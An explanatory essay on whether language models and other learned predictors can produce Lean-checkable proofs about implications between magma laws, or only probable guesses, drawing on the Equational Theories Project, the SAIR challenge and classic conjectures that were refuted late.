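# Can statistical learning produce checkable mathematical proofs, or only plausible implications?

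## What is a formal proof, and what does a proof checker do?

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find mathematical proofs. For most of the field's history, people wrote the search rules by hand. Many recent programs instead contain a language model, a learned system that generates text by predicting what comes next. Given a mathematical question, such a system can generate either a claim that one theorem probably follows from another or a derivation in a computer language. A second program, which uses no learning, then checks the derivation step by step.

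Most published mathematical proofs are informal. They are arguments in ordinary mathematical language for human readers, and they leave out steps. An author may write that the second case "is similar" to the first, for example. A reader who knows the subject can usually supply the missing steps, but occasionally nobody can. A formal proof is a derivation in a fixed formal language, in which every step follows from axioms or earlier steps by a stated rule, so the reader doesn't have to supply anything.

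Here, a statement is any claim that the formal language can express, true or false, so 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5 are both statements. An axiom is a statement that can be used without proof. A rule of inference permits a step from statements of one shape to a statement of another, for example from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a formal system must allow an algorithm to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. An algorithm can therefore also decide whether a finite list of statements is a proof, by applying the same tests to each line.

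### Magmas and laws

Magmas are a convenient example because they are so simple. A magma is a set with one binary operation, a rule that takes two elements of the set and returns an element of the same set. Nothing else is assumed, so x\*y need not equal y\*x, and the placement of brackets can matter. A law is an equation that has to hold for all elements of a magma, such as the commutative law x\*y = y\*x. One law implies another when every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online collaboration that determined whether one law implies the other for every pair among the 4,694 laws in which the operation appears at most four times, about 22 million pairs in all.

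The law x = x\*y implies the law x = x\*x, and the proof takes one line. The first law holds for every y, so we can substitute x for y, which gives the second. Substitution is a rule of inference. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026), a paper about a program that solves such problems, lists all the rules needed for equations: substitute expressions for variables, write s = s, reverse an equality, chain two equalities together, or replace part of an expression with something equal to it. Garrett Birkhoff proved that whenever one law implies another, some finite sequence of these steps leads from the first to the second.

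The converse, that x = x\*x implies x = x\*y, is false. Consider the set {0, 1} with x\*y = y. Then 0\*0 = 0 and 1\*1 = 1, so x = x\*x holds for every element. But when x is 0 and y is 1, x\*y is 1, so x = x\*y fails. A counterexample must satisfy the first law for every choice of elements, but it only has to violate the second law for one choice.

The one-line derivation and the two-element magma are both certificates, objects that let a simple program confirm an answer. Checking the magma takes three multiplications and doesn't require trusting whoever came up with it.

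### Lean and its kernel

Lean is a proof assistant: a language for writing definitions, statements and formal proofs, together with a program that checks them. Most recent work on learned proving uses it. Here is the implication from x = x\*y to x = x\*x in Lean, with `op x y` standing for x\*y:

```lean
theorem first_implies_second (G : Type) (op : G → G → G)
    (h : ∀ x y : G, x = op x y) :
    ∀ x : G, x = op x x := by
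  intro x
  exact h x x
```

Everything before `:= by` is the formal statement. It introduces a set G, an operation `op` on G, and a hypothesis `h` that x = op x y for all x and y. The third line contains the conclusion. The last two lines are the proof, written as tactics, which are commands that carry out one or more proof steps. The tactic `intro x` fixes an arbitrary element x, leaving x = op x x as the goal. Then `exact h x x` proves the goal by applying `h` with x for both variables.

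Lean's kernel accepts or rejects the proof, but the tactics never reach it. The elaborator first runs the tactics and translates the result into a much plainer language. Here the translation is the single expression `fun x => h x x`, a function that takes an element x and returns a proof of x = op x x. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) explains that Lean represents a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by working out its type and comparing it with the statement. The kernel looks up `h` and finds "for all x and y, x = op x y". Substituting x for both variables gives x = op x x. This matches the conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof, and Lean adds the theorem to the results that later proofs can use.

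The converse assumes only that x = op x x for all x, and its goal is x = op x y. The closest available proof is `h x`, but that proves x = op x x, so Lean reports a mismatch. The error message shows only that this attempt failed. Every other attempt will fail too, because the magma on {0, 1} is a counterexample to the converse. Lean can check this refutation as a proof of a different statement, that there is a magma in which x = x\*x holds and x = x\*y does not.

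Lean's developers deliberately keep the kernel small. Tactics can be long programs that search libraries and simplify expressions, and such programs have bugs. *What is the kernel?*, a chapter of a guide to writing a Lean checker, quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on the principle behind the design, the de Bruijn criterion. One can believe a proof despite possible bugs in the search by relying on the small program that checks the result. The same is true when a language model does the searching. An accepted proof can still mislead, mainly because the formal statement may differ from the theorem people had in mind. In rare cases, the checker has a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement.

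Mathematicians use the word "theorem" both for a statement and for a statement together with its proof, but Lean distinguishes the two. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who believe they have proved something, warns that it is easy to define the statement 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean and give it a name. A file that does this compiles, even though it contains no proof that 2 + 2 = 5.

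Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. If `sorry` replaces the two tactic lines above, the file still compiles, with a warning. This is useful for sketching a long argument from the top down, but it can also make an unproved theorem look finished. Lean turns each `sorry` into a use of a special axiom, `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that the editor shows check marks beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on used `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` catches this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. A finished proof should show at most the three standard axioms of Lean's ordinary logic. For the short proof above, the list is empty.

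Most Lean proofs start from Mathlib, the community's library of definitions and theorems. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) puts it at over two million lines, covering most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of what graduate students learn. Human experts review what goes into the library. The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) treats Mathlib's definitions as trustworthy for that reason, in contrast to the large bodies of Lean code that AI systems now generate. Much of the work of writing a Lean proof, for a person or a program, is finding the right theorem in the library.

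### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking a given proof is mechanical because the proof is a finite object and the kernel works through it by fixed rules. It can still take a while. The judge in the SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a competition about implications between laws, allows Lean up to 300 seconds per proof.

One crude way to find a proof is to list all possible derivations in order of length and check each one. The search will eventually reach a proof if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever, and someone who has waited a year cannot tell which case this is. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is provable. Jack Copeland writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* that without such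 a method, finding a proof brings certainty, but "failure leaves us uncertain".

There is no general way to compute how long to search for a proof before concluding that none exists. Suppose we could compute, from any formula, a length that its shortest proof, if it has one, could not exceed. Then we could check every derivation up to that length and, if we found no proof, conclude that the formula has none. This would be a decision method of the kind that Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

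This applies even to structures as simple as magmas. Bolan and colleagues note that whether one law implies another is undecidable in general. It helps to look for a derivation and a counterexample at the same time, trying all magmas with two elements, then three, and so on, but some false implications have only infinite counterexamples. The law x = y\*((y\*(x\*z))\*z) does not imply x = (x\*((x\*x)\*x))\*x, and one magma that shows this is the set of all integers, where x\*y is 2x minus half of y, with the half rounded down. Yet every finite magma that satisfies the first law also satisfies the second. A search through the finite magmas would therefore never find a counterexample, and a search for a derivation would never end either, because the implication is false.

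The same collaboration also asked which implications hold in finite magmas, and more than fifty contributors could not settle one case (or its mirror image, in which the operation runs the other way round). The question is whether x = y\*(x\*((y\*x)\*y)) implies x = ((x\*x)\*x)\*x in every finite magma. They suspect that it does not, but have neither a proof nor a counterexample, and *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) still listed the question as undetermined in March 2026. The program that Kissas describes likewise leaves a problem undecided when its searches run out, and does not count the failure as evidence for "false".

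### What a language model computes

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer t₁, t₂, …, tₙ to a question q is therefore a product:

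P(t₁ … tₙ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

These numbers come from training, in which a program adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, to make the text in a large collection more probable. Later rounds may raise the probability of answers that human raters preferred or, for models that write formal proofs, answers that a proof checker accepted.

Suppose someone asks a model whether x = x\*x implies x = x\*y, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. That number depends on the parameters the model learned in training, and a model trained differently might give 0.2. The implication is false in either case, because there is a magma with two elements that satisfies the first law but not the second. Whether one law implies another depends on all magmas, and nothing in the multiplication above guarantees that an implication the model rates as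 probable is true. A model's probabilities may still agree with the truth very often, and experiments can measure how often they do.

A correct formal proof can also have a low probability, because the product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. If a correct proof has 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, its total probability is less than one per cent, but the kernel will still accept it.

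A learned system that decides whether one law implies another can produce two kinds of output. One is a yes-or-no judgement, perhaps with a probability attached, which nobody can grade without another way of knowing the answer. The other is a certificate, either a formal proof of the implication or a counterexample to it, which Lean can check even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. In the first stage of the SAIR Foundation competition, models gave only the judgement. In the second, every answer must come with a Lean certificate, and the judge rejects any certificate that contains `sorry`.

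## How well can a model guess whether one law implies another?

Grading guesses about implications requires many answers that don't depend on the guesser. The Equational Theories Project provides them. The mathematician Terence Tao launched it in September 2024 to test large-scale collaboration with proof assistants. By 14 April 2025, contributors had determined whether the first law implies the second for all 22,028,942 ordered pairs of the project's 4,694 laws, with Lean checking the proofs and refutations.

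Bolan and colleagues derived most of the 22 million answers from a small number of others by transitivity (if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C). Reversing the operation in both laws, so that x\*y becomes y\*x, also turns one true implication into another. With these two shortcuts, they needed direct proofs for only 10,657 true implications, and automated provers could find a set sufficient for all the rest. The false implications took more ingenuity. Small multiplication tables refuted many, as did linear operations such as x\*y = ax + by, but about two dozen needed constructions of their own. The hardest task was showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817 (the numbers are the project's labels). It took several months, and the Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines.

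Language models contributed little to this. They helped with code, and ChatGPT once guessed a complete set of rewriting rules for the law x\*y = x\*((y\*y)\*z). The contributors verified the guess formally, which settled every implication from that law. On most difficult cases, the models produced no useful ideas that the human participants had not already thought of.

### Three predictors

While the project was still running, some contributors tried to predict from the text of two equations whether one implies the other. Brox (2024), in *Machine learning, first results*, a thread on the project's discussion forum, described a convolutional neural network that he had built with Fernando Vaquerizo. The network slides small learned filters along the characters of the two equations and outputs "yes" or "no". It was small, with four layers according to the thread and five according to the project's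 later paper. The first version classified 99.44% of the test pairs correctly, and longer training raised this to 99.70%. At that accuracy, the network would misclassify about 66,000 of the full set of 22 million pairs.

For the best result, the two researchers used 60% of the pairs to train the network, 20% to decide when to stop training, and 20% to test it. When they cut the training data to 1% of the pairs, about 220,000, the network still reached 99.3%.

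In the thread that Brox started, Adam Topaz reported on a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It had only about one megabyte of parameters, and he trained it on a laptop. It first learned to represent equations as lists of numbers, using about two million randomly generated examples, and then learned to classify pairs. During training, Topaz shuffled the variable names and often swapped the two sides of an equation, since neither change affects what a law means. The transformer was right on about 97% of the test pairs.

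Tao (2026), in *An implication predictor*, instead used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic score selects the better versions. This produced a readable Python program that takes two laws and returns the probability that one implies the other. On random pairs it is right about 98% of the time, mostly by testing the laws on small magmas and trying easy substitutions. Tao then collected harder pairs and evolved a second version, which also tries linear operations and uses a better method for matching the shapes of equations.

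For the hard pairs, he posted eight examples and no overall score. If we count a probability above one half as "yes", the program got five of the eight right. In one of its errors, it gave a probability of 0.63 that x\*(y\*z) = (z\*w)\*w implies x\*(y\*x) = (x\*y)\*z. A counterexample is the set of five elements a, b, c, d and e where a\*a = d, d\*b = e, and every other product is c. Both sides of the first law always equal c, so it holds. The second law fails when x = y = a and z = b, because the left side is a\*(a\*a) = a\*d = c and the right side is (a\*a)\*b = d\*b = e.

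None of the three predictors outputs a proof or a counterexample. When another participant asked about this, Brox replied that the network only classified. Tao's program comes closer, because a small magma that refutes an implication is a certificate, but the program returns only a number.

### What a score of 99% means

Of the 22,028,942 pairs, 8,173,585 are true implications, or 37%. A program that always answers "no" is therefore right 63% of the time.

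A much better rule uses the fact that most true implications start from a law equivalent to x = y. The law x = y requires any two elements to be equal, so it holds only in magmas with at most one element. Such magmas satisfy every law, so x = y implies all the others. Bolan and colleagues found that 1,496 of the laws are equivalent to x = y. Each implies all 4,693 other laws, which gives 7,020,728 true implications, or 86% of all true implications. A program that answers "yes" whenever the first law belongs to this class and "no" otherwise is right on 94.8% of all pairs, without using the second law at all.

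Some laws are easy to recognise as members of the class. In x = y\*(z\*y), for instance, x doesn't occur on the right. If we hold y and z fixed, every element x has to equal the same thing, so there can be only one element. There are 816 laws of this form, with a single variable on one side that is missing from the other. Answering "yes" for these laws alone gives 80.3%. Other members are much harder to recognise. Every known proof that x = (y\*x)\*((x\*z)\*z) belongs to the class came from a computer search.

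| Rule or predictor | Test pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | all pairs | 62.9% |
| "Yes" if the first law is a lone variable equated to an expression without it | all pairs | 80.3% |
| "Yes" if the first law is equivalent to x = y | all pairs | 94.8% |
| Convolutional network, 0.1% of pairs for training | random pairs | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network, 0.5% | random pairs | 98.9% |
| Convolutional network, 1% | random pairs | 99.3% |
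| Convolutional network, 5% | random pairs | 99.6% |
| Convolutional network, 60% | random pairs | 99.7% |
| Transformer | pairs involving laws absent from training | about 97% |
| Program evolved with AlphaEvolve | random pairs | about 98% |

The best network clearly learned more than the rule about x = y, making about 66,000 errors over the whole table compared with the rule's 1.15 million or so. But the network did worse than the rule when trained on only 0.1% of the pairs, and the transformer, at about 97% accuracy, made only about 40% fewer errors than the rule.

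Another cue that needs no derivation is the number of variables. Tao suggested in the thread that the networks might largely be reacting to it, since a law with few variables seldom implies one with more. Brox thought methods for explaining a network's outputs should settle this, and expected to find subtler patterns too.

Statistics on random magmas also carry information about the laws. In *The latent space of equational theories*, Berlioz and Melliès (2026) generated random multiplication tables, typically 1,000 of them, and computed the share of assignments that make each law's equation true in each table. In a magma with eight elements, for example, x = y is true for one assignment in eight. This gave them a list of numbers for each law, which they reduced to three coordinates. Laws with the same number of operations on each side clustered together, and the implications between laws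 ran in surprisingly regular directions. The coordinates contain no derivations, so a learner could pick up regularities like these without finding a proof.

### Leakage from the training data

Vlad Tsyrklevich pointed out in the thread that splitting the pairs at random also lets the training data reveal test answers. If the training data include that A implies B and that B implies C, they already determine that A implies C, even when that pair is in the test set. Negative answers can leak too, because if B implies C but A does not imply C, then A cannot imply B. A network could in principle infer many test answers from the training answers alone, without using the equations.

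The table of answers is highly repetitive. After merging equivalent laws, Berlioz and Melliès were left with 1,415 classes and 4,824 implications between them, from which all the others follow. An exact table of the project's answers compresses to about 40 kilobytes. The convolutional network gives some wrong answers, and its files compress to about 700 kilobytes.

Bolan and colleagues tested whether transitivity could explain the network's accuracy by shrinking the training set. The project had about 600,000 explicit results from which the rest followed, 2.7% of the total, and the network did well when trained on a random sample smaller than that. They concluded that transitivity by itself probably could not explain the accuracy. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out another kind of leakage, because the new test pairs were made up of laws that also appeared in the training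 data. With 1% of the pairs, each law still appears there about 94 times, roughly 47 of them as the first law. If all 47 answers are "yes", the network can treat the law as one that implies everything, whatever its equation looks like.

Topaz's second experiment avoided this by training the transformer only on pairs in which both laws came from a randomly chosen 75% of the laws. Accuracy was again about 97%, including on pairs in which neither law had appeared in training. This is the best evidence among the results on these predictors that a network learned something general from the equations themselves. A law's mirror image, with the operation reversed, may still have been among the training laws, and the test pairs presumably included the usual large share from the class of x = y. But the transformer had to recognise members of that class from their equations, which is sometimes hard.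 Topaz asked how the convolutional network would do on such a split, and Brox said he would try it, but the figures in the project's paper are all for random splits of pairs.

As a control, Brox and Vaquerizo replaced every answer with a coin toss and trained the network again. It scored 49.99%, which suggests that the test labels weren't leaking to the network, since it could have scored well on coin tosses only by having access to them. The control doesn't distinguish between the explanations above, because random labels destroy transitivity, the large class and the link between equations and answers all at once. Daniel Weber objected that the control should keep the structure of the order, and Tao suggested shuffling the laws among their places in it. This would preserve transitivity and the large class and remove only the connection to the equations. If the network scored nearly as well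 on the shuffled data, that would mean its original accuracy depended little on the equations. According to Bolan and colleagues, nobody had done this experiment by December 2025.

The hardest implications barely affect any of these scores. When Brox and Vaquerizo trained their network, the project had not yet settled 362 pairs, so they could not count toward its score. Topaz's transformer answered "no" for all the open conjectures in his copy of the data, as he expected, but a program that always answers "no" would give the same result.

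### Vampire

Vampire is an automated theorem prover for first-order logic that works by symbolic search and uses no language model. To test whether law A implies law B, it assumes A and the negation of B, then derives consequences by fixed rules. If it reaches a contradiction, the implication is true. In a second mode, it looks for a finite magma that satisfies A and violates B.

Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, ran Vampire on every pair without using the answer for one pair to settle another. He alternated between the two modes and raised the time limit as he went, to at most ten minutes per attempt. Vampire proved all 8,173,585 true implications, all but 2,390 of them within the shortest limit. It refuted 13,854,295 of the false ones and left the other 1,062 undecided. Of those, 310 have only infinite counterexamples.

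The convolutional network answers every pair but gets about 66,000 wrong, and its "yes" or "no" answers don't show which ones. Vampire gave no answer on 1,062 pairs, and the answers it did give agree with the project's. For this set of laws, a learned predictor therefore adds no new correct answers. It might be useful for the 57,882 further laws with five operations, where Bolan and colleagues suggest that a network's guess could indicate whether to look for a proof or a counterexample first. They had not tested its accuracy on those laws.

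Contributors to the project translated Vampire's proofs into Lean, partly because such programs can have errors and partly because people can give them the wrong problem. The input formats have their own conventions about which variables "for all" covers, and mistakes over these led contributors to false proofs that law 677 implies law 255 in finite magmas. In March 2026, that implication still had neither a proof nor a counterexample. Contributors did disprove the implication for magmas in general by constructing an infinite magma that satisfies law 677 and violates law 255. The construction gives no finite example, and Brox and Vaquerizo's networks don't help with the finite case because they were trained on the implications for all magmas.

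### Guesses and certificates in the SAIR challenge

In 2026, Tao and Damek Davis organised the SAIR Foundation's competition on the same kind of problem, which required guesses at first and certificates later. In Stage 1, which opened on 14 March, contestants wrote a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes. A cheap language model was given the sheet with each question and answered "true" or "false". According to Tao's blog post announcing the competition, such models were right about 50% of the time without help and about 55% to 60% with a suitable prompt.

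Those percentages are not comparable with the 98% on random pairs, because the organisers balanced the problems. *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, an account of the competition, lists a public "normal" set of 1,000 problems, half of them true, and three "hard" sets of 69, 200 and 400. On the normal set, always answering "no" scores 50%. The rule about a variable missing from one side would score about 73% if the true problems are representative of all true implications. Models that scored 50% were apparently not using even this rule. The hard sets are a better test, because the organisers selected problems that are difficult to solve with the more obvious strategies.

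Submissions closed on 20 April, and several of the cheat sheets brought the models to reasonable accuracy.

In Stage 2, which used Lean certificates, each contestant submitted one Python file of up to 500 kilobytes. On the Solo track, the program had an hour for each problem. On the Marathon track, it received many problems at once, with a shared budget too small to give each one the full reference time. The final evaluation used problems the organisers had held back, including some with laws of five operations. The rules required a proof or a finite counterexample, although Kissas notes that the formal statement for a "no" also allows an infinite magma.

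The program could call one language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The SAIR Foundation fixed the model's reasoning effort at medium and its output limit at 65,536 tokens per call. At high effort, the model had sometimes used up all its tokens on a hard problem and returned nothing. A program could also send Lean's error message back to the model and ask it to try again. In one of the organisers' worked examples, the model took four attempts and a total of 77 seconds to produce a proof that Lean accepted.

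*A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes a program that obtained accepted certificates for all 1,889 problems in the six public sets without calling the model. The program first tries quick counterexamples and direct proofs, then runs longer searches for both. Ma, Zhang and Cázares ran the program themselves, and they make no claim about the held-back set.

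For the official evaluation, there is the result of Kissas, whose solver produced accepted certificates for 199 of 200 problems and came sixth overall. Its proof search derives new laws from the given one and keeps a record of each step. One of his examples asks whether x\*((y\*z)\*w) = x implies ((a\*b)\*c)\*d = a. The proof can go as follows:

1. The given law says that multiplying any element on the right by something of the form (p\*q)\*r changes nothing. So if z is (p\*q)\*r, then y\*z is just y, and the given law becomes x\*(y\*w) = x.
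2. In this new law, let w be p\*q. By the same new law, y\*(p\*q) is y, which leaves x\*y = x.
3. Every product therefore equals its left factor, and ((a\*b)\*c)\*d reduces to a.

The solver was much weaker on false implications that have no finite counterexample. It tries only one fixed infinite magma and its mirror image, and Kissas reports limited success on such problems.

We can learn little from Stage 2 about how well gpt-oss-120b can prove theorems, because programs like these are at or near the top of the range. Stage 2 does show how differently the two kinds of answer respond to tuning. Ma and colleagues also tried their program on 800 published problems of the kind used to evaluate Stage 1. Its general search failed on twelve of these, all starting from the law x = (y\*x)\*(x\*z), so they stored a nine-element magma in the program that refutes all twelve. The program matched the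 published answers on all 800 problems, but because it was tuned on some of them, this is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. The twelve certificates are still as good as any others, because Lean checks the magma's stored table against each pair of laws.

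## Why is a very probable implication not a proof?

Anyone betting on whether one law implies another, for a randomly chosen pair, should follow a predictor that is right 99.7% of the time. But mathematicians usually want to build on a particular implication that wasn't chosen at random, combining it with other results, sometimes hundreds of them. High average accuracy is much less useful for that.

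### Long chains of probable steps

Suppose that each step of an argument is right with probability 0.997 and that errors are independent. All n steps are then right with probability 0.997ⁿ, which is about 0.97 for ten steps, 0.74 for a hundred and 0.05 for a thousand. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this worry to David Hume. They point out that even with one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error. The conclusion of a proof with an error may still be true, but the proof no longer gives a reason to believe it.

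Bolan and colleagues report that the longest chain of implications between inequivalent laws, among the 4,694 laws of the Equational Theories Project, has length 15. A chain of that length would leave a probability of about 0.96 that every implication in it is correct. But deriving a single implication can take many more than 15 steps.

Errors are often correlated, because one misunderstanding can cause several of them. If each step is right with probability 0.997, the probability that a chain of a hundred steps is right can therefore be anywhere from 0.70, if no two errors ever fall in the same chain, to 0.997, if the steps are always either all right or all wrong. For a thousand steps, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.997.

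Correlated errors make a single chain more reliable, but they make a second argument less valuable. Two independent arguments of a hundred steps each, for the same conclusion, both fail with probability 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07. If both rely on the same faulty lemma, the second adds almost nothing. Viteri and DeDeo think people trust long proofs because there are several routes to the same claim. They analysed 48 proofs from the proof assistant Coq and four texts written by people, including Euclid's geometry, and found many claims that support each other by several paths. In their model of belief, confidence in such a network can jump to near certainty even when one step in a hundred is wrong, which does not happen with a simple chain. The model describes how people come to believe things, and it applies to false beliefs as well as true ones.

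Language models can later recognise some of their own errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) took invalid steps from proofs by nine leading models and asked each model whether its own step followed. In one example, GPT-5.2 rejected a step it had written and rated the mistake as trivial. But we can't multiply a model's error rates in writing and checking a proof as if the two kinds of error were independent. A proof checker tests every step, so this calculation isn't needed.

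### What one false implication can do

Every magma satisfies x = x, but only magmas with at most one element satisfy x = y. Accepting that x = x implies x = y therefore means accepting that no magma has more than one element. It also adds errors elsewhere in the table of implications. Every law A implies x = x, and x = y implies every law B, so by transitivity every law implies every other. Applying transitivity to a table with one wrong entry among 22,028,942 thus produces a table with 13,855,357 wrong entries, and accuracy drops from over 99.99999% to 37%.

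A predictor is unlikely to get that pair wrong, but less obvious errors can be just as bad. One example is the false claim that x = x\*x implies x = x\*y. Swapping the operation's inputs leaves the first law unchanged and turns the second into x = y\*x, so anyone who accepts the claim must also accept that x = x\*x implies x = y\*x. Together, the two implications make x\*y equal to both x and y, so x = y for every x and y. But the operation that returns the smaller of two numbers satisfies x = x\*x, even though not all numbers are equal.

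Adding the false claim to Lean as an axiom would make every statement provable, because the axiom would contradict the two-element counterexample, which Lean can already check, and anything follows from a contradiction.

Errors do less damage in ordinary mathematics than in an automated search for derivations. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) notes that published proofs often contain mistakes, and cites Jeremy Avigad's argument that standard mathematical methods work partly because they are robust against small ones. Mathematicians who derive something absurd also usually go back and look for the mistake, whereas a search program does so only if someone has built in a test for absurd results. The search may even favor false implications, since they are often the shortest route to a goal.

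Contradictions between answers can reveal errors. If a predictor answers "yes" to whether A implies B and whether B implies C, but "no" to whether A implies C, at least one of the three answers must be false. Finding out which takes a proof or a counterexample.

### Averages and single cases

High average accuracy does not show which implications a predictor gets wrong. A predictor could be wrong about all 10,657 implications that needed direct proofs in the Equational Theories Project and still be right about more than 99.9% of all pairs.

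*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the general problem with a user who has one question and a model's answer to it. The user can estimate the model's average accuracy from other questions whose answers are known, but that average does not guarantee that this particular answer is correct.

A predictor's "yes" answers become less reliable when we search for useful implications among candidates that are mostly false. Suppose a predictor is right on 99.7% of true implications and 99.7% of false ones. On random pairs, 37% of which are true, about 99.5% of its "yes" answers are right. If we instead search a million candidates of which only one in a thousand is true, the predictor says "yes" to 997 of the 1,000 true implications and to 2,997 of the 999,000 false ones. About three quarters of its "yes" answers are then wrong, even though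 its error rates on true and false implications haven't changed.

An implication is most useful when its first law is weak and its second is strong, but few such implications hold. A search for the most useful implications among those the predictor labels true therefore tends to find false ones that it mislabeled. The predictor's accuracy on these candidates may also be well below 99.7%, because that figure was measured on random pairs.

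### Conjectures that held for a very long time

Numerical evidence for a conjecture has a similar weakness. People can only check numbers that are small enough to compute with, and these aren't a random sample of all numbers.

In 1919 George Pólya considered the claim that, up to any bound above 1, at least half of the natural numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). He showed that the claim would imply the Riemann hypothesis, and it became known as Pólya's conjecture, though he never conjectured it. Brian Haselgrove proved it false in 1958. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257, so someone who had checked the first 900 million bounds would have found no exception.

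Mertens conjectured in 1897 that a running total, M(x), always stays between −√x and √x. To calculate M(x), we go through each number up to x, adding 1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracting 1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and doing nothing if a prime divides it more than once. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 without finding a specific x at which it fails. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, later computed M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶ and the conjecture holds throughout that range. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) reports that, apart from some very small x, M(x) stays between −0.571√x and 0.571√x in Hurst's computation. Yet Hurst also proved that M(x) exceeds 1.82√x for infinitely many x.

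We still don't know where the Mertens conjecture first fails. Kim and Nguyen (2025) proved in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* that the first failure comes no later than about e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with more than eight quintillion digits.

The third case concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x, and the logarithmic integral li(x), a formula that approximates it. *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) reports that in 1793 Gauss found li(x) was larger than π(x) for every x from 2 to 3,000,000 and conjectured that it always is. Chao and Plymen write in *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* that by 1914 there was "overwhelming numerical evidence" for this. That year J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often, which disproved the conjecture.

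Littlewood's proof did not show where π(x) first exceeds li(x). In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that this happens before 10^(10^(10^34)). Chao and Plymen lowered the bound to about 1.398 × 10³¹⁶ and found at least 10¹⁵⁴ consecutive integers near that point for which π(x) is larger. *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (2025) reports that computations have found no such x up to 10¹⁹.

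Littlewood's theorem helps explain why the computations were so misleading. By the theorem, π(x) repeatedly exceeds li(x) by at least a constant times √x × log log log x / log x. The triple logarithm goes to infinity, but it is only about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and 1.9 at 10³¹⁶, so extending the computation by another billion billion numbers barely changes it.

### What is the probability of a theorem?

A mathematical statement with a definite meaning is either true or false, so it isn't obvious what it would mean to give it a probability of 0.9. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it requires that logically equivalent statements get the same probability and that every logical truth gets probability 1. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that a reasoner who obeys these constraints cannot be uncertain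 about logical facts. A reasoner who accepts the axioms would have to give probability 1 to every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that relaxes this requirement by treating probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, the algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement in a formal language. This is the price of an imaginary share that is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover keeps listing new theorems, which limit what the shares can be worth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives an example: once there is a proof that P and Q are not both true, a share in P and a share in Q can together be worth at most one dollar. The algorithm has to set its prices so that no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while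 risking only a limited loss.

Any law that sets a lone variable equal to an expression not containing it implies every other law. If the market kept pricing these implications at 0.6, a trader could buy them all and profit as the proofs came in, so the prices must approach 1. For statements that look random, such as the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, the price settles near the observed frequency, here about one in ten, until someone computes the digit.

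These are guarantees about the long run. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) points out that the prices become logically coherent in the limit but may be incoherent at any finite time. A false statement may have a price of 0.99 today, and there is no known date after which this becomes impossible. The 0.9 that a language model gives to "yes" lacks even the long-run guarantee.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from how mathematicians argue about open problems. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If we know of no connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", we can multiply the two probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2. This estimate grows without limit, so by this argument the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes has probability 1. Correcting for the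 fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, and for similar facts about other divisors, raises the estimate by about 30%.

But the same argument gives probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime. One of two consecutive numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The calculation was correct given the facts it used, but this additional fact overturns its conclusion. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty due to chance, which the probability measures, from the possibility that someone will notice a connection the argument ignored, which it doesn't measure.

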